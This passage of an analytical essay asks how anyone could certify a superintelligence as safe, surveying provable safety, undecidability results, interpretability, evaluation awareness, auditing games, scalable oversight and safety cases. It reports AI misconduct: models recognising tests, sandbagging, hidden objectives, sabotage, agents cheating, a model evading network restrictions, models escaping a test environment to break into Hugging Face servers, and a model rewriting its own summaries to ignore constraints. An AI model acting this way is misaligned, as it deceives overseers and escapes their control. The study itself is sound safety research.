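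A paper by Dalrymple and colleagues addresses this gap. Bengio, Russell and Tegmark co-wrote it and support the Statement, so it is a useful guide to what some prominent signatories might accept. Its approach to guaranteeing safety has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification. The guarantee may be a full proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

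For an AI system that designs drugs, the specification might limit how toxic a molecule can be, and the world model would predict what each molecule does in the body. The verifier would prove that every molecule the system releases stays within the limit. Without a world model, the verifier could check only the formula the system outputs, not its effect on the patient. But if the model is wrong about human cells, the drug may be poisonous even though the proof is valid.

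Errors in the model add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a system provably meets its specification in the model for *n* steps, it will meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99% over 10,000 steps but only 37% over a million. A superintelligence that ran much of the economy would take a million steps very quickly.

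Critics doubt that anyone could build a good enough model. *On Controllability of AI (2020)* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thinks that a safety proof could become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories, and that a provably safe design would probably need an infeasible amount of computation. The worry about physics seems the weaker of the two. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are accurate in the domains that matter, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those domains. People are harder to model than particles, and for them Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible actions and proving safety for all of them. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but if the range is wide enough to include everything people really do, the verifier may be able to prove little.

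They also argue that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI system able to carry out complicated plans to harm humanity would itself need one. This does not quite answer the critics, because a system could cause harm by modeling one plan that works, whereas a verifier needs a model that covers every plan that might. Their better reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least puts them in writing, where other people can dispute them.

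Recent research treats the reliability of learned world models as an open problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, finds that accurate prediction is not enough to make such a model safe, because errors in memory, planning or feedback can also lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates itself. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model and also build a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can reason about. It cites work on measuring how far such a simplification departs from what it describes, which would give ε a value, at least for modest systems.

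Writing the specification is a political task as well as a technical one. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. A proof could therefore convince every scientist and still not meet the Statement's second condition if the public had no part in deciding what the system must not do.

### What the undecidability results rule out

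Some computer scientists argue that proof of safety is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained (2016)* applies Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Never harms humans" is true of some programs but not others, so no general test for it can exist.

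Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) give an intuitive version of the proof in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. Suppose a verifier could examine any program and always determine correctly whether it was aligned. A programmer could then write a program that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, misbehaving if the verdict is "aligned" and behaving well if it is "misaligned". The verifier would be wrong about this program either way, so no verifier can be right about every program.

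Rice's theorem is about methods that must work for any program. Melo and colleagues stress that developers do not have to verify arbitrary programs. They can combine components with proven properties in ways that preserve those properties, and so build an unlimited number of provably aligned systems. The theorem leaves open whether some restricted class of programs contains a system that is both very capable and provably safe. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* asserts that such restrictions cannot help with a superintelligence, but this does not follow from the theorem.

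Melo and colleagues also describe a filter that checks each output of a system and replaces any bad one with a harmless default. It is easy to prove that the filter blocks every output it classifies as bad, but somebody still has to write a filter that recognises harm. A filter that checks outputs one at a time may also miss a harmful plan whose steps each look harmless.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the impossibility argument to systems that rewrite themselves. He accepts that a verifier could check one fixed, finite system by exhaustive search, though the search may take too long to be practical. A system with a 1,000-bit input, about 125 characters of text, has roughly 10³⁰¹ possible inputs. He then proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system's safety status will stay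 the same after it next modifies itself, and concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate.

His theorem is narrower than this conclusion suggests. It assumes a method of self-modification that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. A developer could allow only changes that come with a proof that they preserve safety, though the system would then have to forgo some safe changes that nobody can prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita himself says that proof-carrying code gives up some generality in this way. He does not claim that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

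These results matter less for a default ban than for a tripwire. Under a tripwire, the regulator must find the danger in whatever developers build, which is close to the problem that Rice's theorem shows is unsolvable. Under a default ban, the certifier can refuse every system submitted without a proof of safety. Some safe systems would stay illegal, but the certifier would never have to classify all possible programs.

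### Explaining a system from the inside

A third standard requires researchers to understand a system's internal workings well enough to predict what it will do. Finke discusses a version from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. Researchers would list all the "features", or distinct concepts, that a network uses, establish when each arises, and show that together they account for the network's outputs.

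This would address the weakness in behavioural testing that Santos-Grueiro identifies. Two systems that behave identically in every test may still differ inside, and a researcher who found a feature that responds to signs of testing could examine what the network does with it. Such knowledge could also support the other two standards. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that interpretability might let researchers split a single model into parts whose failure rates can be combined, as engineers do with the parts of a reactor. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use interpretability to extract algorithms from a network for verification.

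Nobody can predict the individual actions of a mind much cleverer than their own, but certifying that it is safe does not require this. A novice who watches a grandmaster play another novice can predict who will win without predicting the moves. Similarly, researchers might be able to establish that a system will not deceive its operators without being able to predict how it will prove a theorem.

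A more serious difficulty is that an explanation covering 99% of a network's computation may leave out the 1% that matters, especially if that part is active only in rare situations. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that a model can contain a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger. Finding no dangerous feature is therefore weak evidence of safety unless researchers can show that they would have found one. Outsiders could partly check this by asking researchers to predict from a model's internals how it will behave in new situations before anyone runs it. The predictions would be easy to score, but a good score would cover only the situations the outsiders thought of.

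The amount of work is another obstacle, since no team could read through billions of weights by hand. AI systems could write the explanations, but then somebody would have to check those systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to check a general system completely must itself be general, so it needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. This argument would be weaker if the explanations were easy to check, as mathematical proofs are, but nobody has an equivalent of a proof checker for the claim that a feature represents "deception".

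### The first critical attempt

All three standards become harder to meet if the strongest systems differ in kind from those that researchers can safely study. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that the strongest systems do differ in this way. Like Scher and colleagues, they think humanity could not recover from a failure of these systems. Researchers would therefore have to run every experiment on systems too weak to overpower humanity, and the safety method would have to work the first time they tried it on a system strong enough to do so.

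The argument holds even if capabilities grow smoothly. Suppose a system would try to seize power whenever it judged its chance of success to be above 50%. Researchers test versions whose chances would be 10%, 20% and 40%, and all of them behave perfectly. The next version has a 60% chance and tries to seize power, and the earlier tests gave no warning of this. Researchers could try to stage a fake opportunity to take over, but a very capable system might recognise it as a test.

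Those who favour gradual progress can reply that it is doubtful a system would be this competent. It would have to keep a hidden goal through several rounds of training and accurately estimate its chances of success. Earlier, less capable versions would probably misjudge their chances and act too soon, which would warn people while they could still respond. Overseers would also learn from each version and could use it to help check the next.

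Ball argues more broadly for learning from experience. In the debate that Shapira hosted, he said that societies usually build a technology, discover its harms in use, and then write standards based on what they learned. He said that rules officials write without that experience tend to be unrealistic. He thinks people who imagine risks in advance overstate them because they forget that society adapts. He suggested that anyone shown today's generative AI five years ago would have predicted the end of elections and of software engineering jobs. He also expects that by about 2030, AI systems will be better than any person at mathematics, law and programming but unable to take over the world.

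Tegmark agreed that learning from mistakes worked for cars and fire. But he argued that it stops working once a technology is so powerful that a single mistake is too many, and he considered superintelligence more powerful than hydrogen bombs. Ball pointed out that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, without any runaway process. Tegmark answered that humans were part of all those loops and set their pace. He said a loop without humans could run much faster, like the chain reaction in a nuclear bomb.

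Tegmark also cited a calculation he had made with three MIT graduate students about recursive oversight, in which weaker systems supervise stronger ones in a chain. In their most optimistic scenario, the oversight failed 92% of the time. A figure like this depends heavily on how much stronger each system is than its supervisor, so smaller steps or better supervision methods could change it a great deal. It is a reason to doubt recursive oversight, but it provides little evidence about other plans.

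Ball put the chance that AI takes control of the world and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%. Tegmark put the chance that humanity loses control at more than 90% if governments did not regulate. With forecasts this far apart, they would read the same evidence differently. If ten generations of models behaved well, Ball would see the normal record of a maturing technology, while Tegmark could say that none of the ten had been able to take control.

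When a safety method is tested on weaker systems, failure is more informative than success. If the method fails on a weak model, that is good evidence against relying on it for a stronger one. A success could mean either that the method works or that the model was too weak to defeat it. Researchers could make success more informative by stating in advance why a method should keep working as models become more capable and where it should start to break down, then testing those predictions.

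### What a certifier could say

After *n* independent trials without a failure, a certifier relying on statistical evidence could say with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than about 3 in *n* situations. This holds only if those situations resemble the trials and the system behaves the same when nobody is testing it. For a superintelligence, most of the disagreement is about whether those two conditions would be met.

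With a formal proof, the certifier could say that the system will always meet a published specification, or will violate it with at most a stated probability, if the world model is right and the hardware runs the code the proof covers. This is the strongest of the three statements and the easiest for a distrustful government to check, but it would not cover any harm the specification left out.

If researchers had explained the system's internals, the certifier could say that they know why it behaves as it does and have found nothing in it that would make it turn on its operators, even in untested situations. The certifier would also have to say how much of the system the explanation covers. Tegmark might accept less than any of this at first. He told Ball that he would be very happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system will not overthrow the US government.

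## What alignment experiments have shown

To look for progress in alignment, a certifier could start with safety benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks used to score a model for faults such as deception or bias. Outsiders can rerun the tests and compare scores from year to year. But scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with alignment research.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

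*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general knowledge and reasoning across dozens of models. Many safety scores closely tracked general capability and training compute. For example, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions may largely measure how much the model knows. A developer could therefore raise its safety scores just by training a larger model and present the improvement as safety research.

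This correlation suggests that some faults fade as models improve, which may be true of the faults these benchmarks cover. It gives no reason to expect the same of faults that get worse with capability, such as skilful deception. A certifier who relied on these scores would also record progress even in a year when alignment researchers had learned nothing.

Experiments can help separate gains in alignment from gains in general capability by holding capability roughly constant. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that remove particular faults. Each method trained an existing model for about half an hour, so a better safety score was unlikely to come from greater general capability. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics,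 general knowledge or following instructions.

### Models that recognise tests

A more capable model may also score better because it can tell that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro warns about systems that behave well only when they see signs of a test, and this concern becomes more serious as models get better at detecting those signs.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The collection had 413 test records and 333 real ones. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older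 ones.

A model that scores 0.89 still mistakes some tests for real use, so a certifier can learn something by testing it. The exact figures are less reliable than the trend, because rewording the questions alone changed some scores by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The real sessions also came from public sources, so they may not resemble what any company's users send.

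Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, assuming it answers honestly. To measure what models notice unprompted, researchers count how often the models mention testing in their written reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in 2025. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 20.6% in experimental models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, and at 1–2% in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The comparison is weak because the models differ. In another Apollo test, cited by Li and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs.

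Following one line of models through training gives better evidence. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes joint work by Apollo and OpenAI on OpenAI's o3 and newer models. According to OpenAI, these models reasoned more about grading and oversight over part of their training that was meant to improve capability. The increase appeared in games and capability tests as well as alignment tests. This suggests that developers may produce the problem unintentionally.

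The rate at which models mention being tested does not always rise. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports extremely low rates in its own tests. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lower rate could mean that the model noticed fewer tests or only mentioned fewer. Visible signs can also mislead researchers looking for reward-seeking, a tendency to chase whatever the grader prefers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found that visible signs of reward-seeking did not keep pace with training, while a measurement that did not depend on the models' written reasoning showed the expected rise.

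Researchers disagree about how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed their awareness of testing, and less when researchers added it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Both findings could be right, because the effect may depend on the model and the test. If so, a certifier would have to measure it for each new system.

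Researchers have had some success in correcting for a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its internal activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. They could confirm that the correction worked because they had trained the behaviour in themselves and knew what to expect. Nobody could confirm it this way for a new superintelligence, because there would be no record of how it behaves in real use.

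Some evaluators have become more cautious. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) warns that evaluation awareness increasingly affects tests for deception and loss of control. One outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. Such a refusal would keep the model off the market under a default ban, but not under a tripwire.

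### Searching for planted faults

Auditors may miss a fault even when the model doesn't recognise that it is being audited. Auditing games measure how often this happens. One team plants a fault in a model, and a second team has to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers can score the second team because they know what the fault is.

In March 2025, Marks and colleagues published a game in which the planted fault was a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found it. With so few teams, the true success rate could be from about 19% to 99%. More games would narrow this range, but *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and that recruiting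 enough expert auditors is almost impossible.

Researchers can repeat auditing tests as often as they like when the auditor is an AI. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts.

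The tools that examined a model's internals did worse. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% for the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by about four percentage points for the hardest. They did help in particular cases. For example, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chat, in 8 of 16 with a tool that lists the concepts active inside the network, and in 15 of 16 with the tool that wrote varied prompts. These results are discouraging for anyone who hopes to certify a system by explaining its internals, although better interpretability tools could change them.

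How the researchers trained a model affected the auditor's success as much as the auditor's tools did. The average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest type of model and 22.2% for the hardest. An auditor's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how well the faults were hidden.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. They did not train the saboteurs to hide. A researcher working with an AI auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours, a result that random guessing would produce one time in 32. The agent alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence was lost when about 2,100 transcripts were summarized. The researcher found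 it by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

The UK AI Security Institute's game was much harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. This time an opposing team was trying to make the auditors fail. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly and had wrongly flagged all three normal models as sandbagging. In a second phase, they could also train the models, and they classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from coin flips.

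Taylor and colleagues had more success in removing underperformance than in detecting it. Training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every underperforming model. A developer could train every model this way without knowing which ones need it. However, Taylor and colleagues caution that planted underperformance may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in a model on its own. The training also requires somebody to know the correct answer, which will be harder on tasks that no human can do.

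Audits are still far less reliable than a certifier would want. The best tool in *AuditBench* had a miss rate of 42%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a miss rate below 1% would take about 300 independent games without a miss. Even 300 successes would cover only the kinds of fault people had thought to plant. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge on their own.

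### Overseers weaker than the system they check

The auditors in these games were people, or AI systems examining models of broadly similar ability. A superintelligence would be far more capable than its auditors. *Scalable oversight* is the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system.

Early results were encouraging but modest. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, found that people who consulted an unreliable AI assistant did better than the assistant alone or people without it. A year later, Burns and colleagues studied weak-to-strong generalisation by training strong models on labels from weaker ones to see whether the strong models could exceed their supervisors, as summarised in *Confirmation bias* (2025). A model that can do this is useful, but that doesn't show it would stay honest if it had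 a reason to mislead its supervisor.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how the success of oversight changes with the capability gap between an overseer and its opponent. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side was the overseer and the other tried to defeat oversight, and gave each model a chess-style Elo rating for each role. If the opponent's rating exceeds the overseer's by *d* points, the overseer wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)). The overseer therefore wins 50% of the time when the ratings are equal and about 9% of the time when its rating is 400 points lower.

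They then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, using ratings from a public leaderboard, and estimated how often an overseer would control a system 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two arguing AI systems is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | 13.5% |
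| Backdoor Code | Notice a flaw deliberately put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Tegmark, one of the researchers, was probably citing the paper's calculation when he gave a 92% failure rate in his debate with Ball. That figure is close to the published rates for Wargames (about 91%) and Backdoor Code (about 90%), and higher than the rate for Debate, the paper's most optimistic case.

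These estimates already account for recursive oversight, which splits the gap into steps. Whether the steps help depends on which side has the advantage when both are equally capable. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point to either side's rating in the game. If overseers have a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single step succeeds 9% of the time. Each of four 200-point steps succeeds 76% of the time, and all four succeed 33% of the time (0.76⁴). If neither side has an advantage, one step succeeds 1% of the time and four steps only 0.3%, because each step is another chance to fail.

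The repeated risk also matters after certification. Engels and colleagues point out that if each new generation brings the same chance of losing control for good, the chance of keeping control shrinks exponentially. With a 10% risk of loss per generation, the chance of keeping control would fall below one half after seven generations.

In Debate and Wargames, more capable models became better overseers but hardly better opponents, while in Backdoor Code, opponents gained more from capability than overseers did. Researchers could make progress by finding forms of oversight in which, as in Debate, greater capability helps the overseer more than the opponent. A certifier could ask developers to show that their overseers improve at least as fast as the systems they check.

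The success rates are not forecasts for a superintelligence, because the researchers instructed the models to play their roles, the tasks were simple, and the estimates extend straight lines fitted to models from early 2025 or before. Nobody knows what rating a superintelligence would have on this scale. In Backdoor Code, stronger models won more often because more of the flaws they wrote worked. They were no better at hiding a working flaw from the overseer, which makes the result less alarming than it looks.

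### Automated alignment researchers

Experiments like these might advance much faster if AI systems could do alignment research themselves. The study by Chen and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, is the most direct test so far of whether they can. The researchers chose ten faults that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and revealing private information. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing training methods, trying them on a small model and sharing the results.

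Chen and colleagues scored the agents on the share of the possible improvement that their methods achieved. A method that raised a model's benchmark result from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results of three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so that an agent could not succeed by improving on one alone. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the researchers kept secret from the agents. The methods they selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

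The comparison with people covered seven of the ten faults. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, spent up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas in total. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents could see their scores and try again, but the human researchers each submitted an idea without being able to test and revise it. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the best of many noisy measurements favours methods that scored well by luck. If all 150 methods were equally good, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above their true quality. Researchers at leading companies, with more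 time and resources, might also have had better ideas. A fairer comparison would give agents and humans the same number of attempts and then measure the winning methods again.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. People still chose the faults and built the benchmarks, which may be the harder part of the work. The agents also needed supervision. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, though none of those runs produced a reported method.

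One smaller experiment comes closer to the case that matters for superintelligence, in which a weaker system has to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples. But the two models were only two points apart on a standard capability index (156 and 158), so the experiment provides little evidence about larger gaps. The early version had also received some alignment training before the experiment.

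These results are a reason to shorten Scher and colleagues' estimate of a decades-long halt, at least for faults that people can already define and measure. The case for shortening it is much weaker for problems that appear only in stronger systems, because there is no score for agents to improve.

Agents could also produce research on such problems that looks right but isn't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard to check. Even if no AI system tried to sabotage the work, people and agents could overlook the same systematic errors and become confident in a method that fails. This would be worse than finding no method, because people wouldn't know that they still lacked one. Scientists might even reach a sincere consensus based on such errors, and the Statement's scientific condition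 would then appear to be met when it wasn't.

Chen and colleagues suggest a way to look for faults that nobody has measured yet. Researchers could train a model on how earlier generations of AI systems were trained and what went wrong with them, then use it to forecast the faults of the next generation. Outsiders could record the forecasts before the new systems were built and check them afterwards. A long record of accurate forecasts would be better evidence about stronger systems than a high score on known faults.

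## How developers document their safety claims

Certifiers would have to rely heavily on documents that developers write about their own systems. Researchers and some companies now favour a format called the safety case, which comes from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

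Safety cases suit a default ban because the developer has to argue that its system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies them to training as well as release, which a ban on development would require.

### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run experiments in its laboratory. The company's *claim* is that the agent will not sabotage the research. Its *argument* is that the agent could do so only by falsifying results, and that a monitor would catch this. Its *evidence* is that the monitor caught 990 of 1,000 false results that testers had planted. Its *assumptions* include that the agent's own falsifications would look like the planted ones, and that somebody will act on the monitor's alerts. It also lists *defeaters*, which are conditions that would invalidate the argument even if the evidence is accurate, such as the agent learning which results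 the monitor checks.

Separating these parts lets outsiders accept the evidence and still dispute an assumption. An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 shows how much can depend on a single assumption. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands* describes how a model in training got around network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic switch meant to stop the training failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A safety case based on the monitor would have been correct that it detects such behaviour, but its assumption that detection stops the behaviour would have been false.

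### Four kinds of argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four ways to argue that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

- Inability: the system could not cause one even if it tried.
- Control: safeguards such as monitoring and containment would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause one, but it would not.
- Deference: credible AI advisers judge that a much more powerful system is safe.

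A developer of superintelligence could hardly argue that the system is unable to cause serious harm, since it would be better than people at planning an attack. An argument based on control also looks weak if the estimates by Engels and colleagues are even roughly right, because overseers usually lost to much stronger opponents. The remaining arguments rely on trustworthiness, which alignment research tries to achieve, or on deference to AI advisers, which only works if the advisers are trustworthy themselves.

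A certifier should ask which kind of argument supported each of a company's past successes. Safety cases that relied on inability or control would show only that the models were weak or well guarded, which is little reason to lift the ban.

### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) is a worked example of an argument from trustworthiness. Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Researchers would train the agent to be honest through debate. Two copies of the agent argue about an answer, each trying to expose flaws in the other's claims, and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that a judge who could not find a flaw alone can recognise one when a debater points it out.

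The safety case claims that the agent has become good at debate and that a system good at debate is mostly honest. It also claims that the agent will not become much less honest during use, because training continues, and that the company uses it in a setting that can tolerate some errors.

All four claims must be true for the case to hold. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the case would have only a 66% chance of holding. To be 99% confident in the conclusion, a certifier would need about 99.75% confidence in each claim.

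Buhl and colleagues call their case a sketch because several of its steps are still open research problems:

- Training can only reward strategies that the system tries. A system could avoid trying the best honest arguments, and its trainers might wrongly conclude that it had nothing left to learn. The case needs a guarantee that the system explores enough, and nobody has one.
- A dishonest debater might build an argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the faulty step. The judge could then reward the lie.
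- Human judges make systematic mistakes. If they consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, debate would train the system to provide it.
- Training during use has to correct any new dishonesty before it does serious damage, and researchers have yet to show that it would.

The tolerance for errors is also hard to establish, because the errors may not be random. Suppose the agent lies in 1% of its answers, and the company acts on a finding only when three separate answers support it. If the lies are random, all three answers will be lies about once in a million times. But an agent that chooses when to lie could tell three lies about the same finding, then answer honestly the next 297 times, and still have an error rate of 1%.

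Even a finished version of this case would not justify lifting a ban on superintelligence, because it covers only settings where no single error is disastrous. It is still useful to a certifier because it splits the vague question of whether alignment is solved into smaller ones. Researchers could report each year which steps they had proved, which they had only tested, and which had failed.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

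In July 2026, two OpenAI models looking for answers to a benchmark escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI investigated and found that it had inadvertently trained the models to cheat and to communicate with each other.

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* two months later. The company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

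*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 in the Chinese business outlet Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed procedure. The training team would write a safety case covering alignment, containment and monitoring. Another employee would write a dissent looking for flaws in it, and the team would have to answer. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review the result, and any of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, training would pause automatically. This rule alone would not have stopped the September run, because somebody acknowledged the alert.

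Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for tending to write safety cases after building the system, which departs from established practice in safety-critical industries. OpenAI's guidelines partly meet this criticism because they would require the team to make its case before or during training. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and not to deployment inside or outside the company.

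Outsiders would see only part of this. According to 卜, OpenAI would publish the results of its investigations into serious incidents and give auditors enough access to check the safety cases, which would also go to internal oversight bodies. The public might therefore read about the runs that went wrong without seeing the safety cases that allowed the others to go ahead. The Indian Express adds that developers would keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, and would block a model that recognised tests too often. If OpenAI published how often is too often, outsiders could at least see whether it later relaxed the limit.

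In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about relying on a list of known risks, which can leave out the one that matters. He also wanted more people to have a veto, including the board and technical staff, and attempts at misbehaviour to count as incidents even when safeguards prevent them. Counting attempts would give outsiders much better evidence about alignment, because a year without a successful escape could mean either that the models never tried or that they tried 500 times and the sandbox contained them.

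By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal advisory group may review its decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Outsiders have also started to examine the underlying claims. Apollo Research will test, among other things, whether training gave the models an incentive to subvert safeguards, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

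### Incident reports and capability measures

OpenAI has also begun to publish reports of incidents more systematically. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company saying that decisions about AI development need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". In one of the six cases, an unreleased model rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work so that it would disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this.

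These reports could show a certifier what kinds of misbehaviour occur, but OpenAI warned against using them to infer how often. Twenty-seven edits would be alarming in 1,000 sessions but might not be in 100 million. Any employee can propose an incident for disclosure, but technical staff decide whether to publish it, so the number of reports depends partly on the company's choices.

A later OpenAI proposal has the same weakness. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, want shared standards that limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each capability threshold, and the limits could change as confidence in alignment grew. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could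 escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They leave open how anyone would enforce the limits.

OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives a passage of *N* pieces a probability *P*, its perplexity is *P*^(−1/*N*), and lower is better. Perplexity depends on how the software splits the text. If a model gives a passage a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, its perplexity is 10 if the software splits the passage into 100 pieces, but about 6.3 if it splits the passage into 125.

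OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories cannot easily compare their figures and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores over time, but InfoCom notes that the scores come from OpenAI's internal code and third parties cannot verify them. A developer that wanted to delay a safety review could currently choose a measurement that kept its model on the permitted side of the threshold.

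### The model that OpenAI held back

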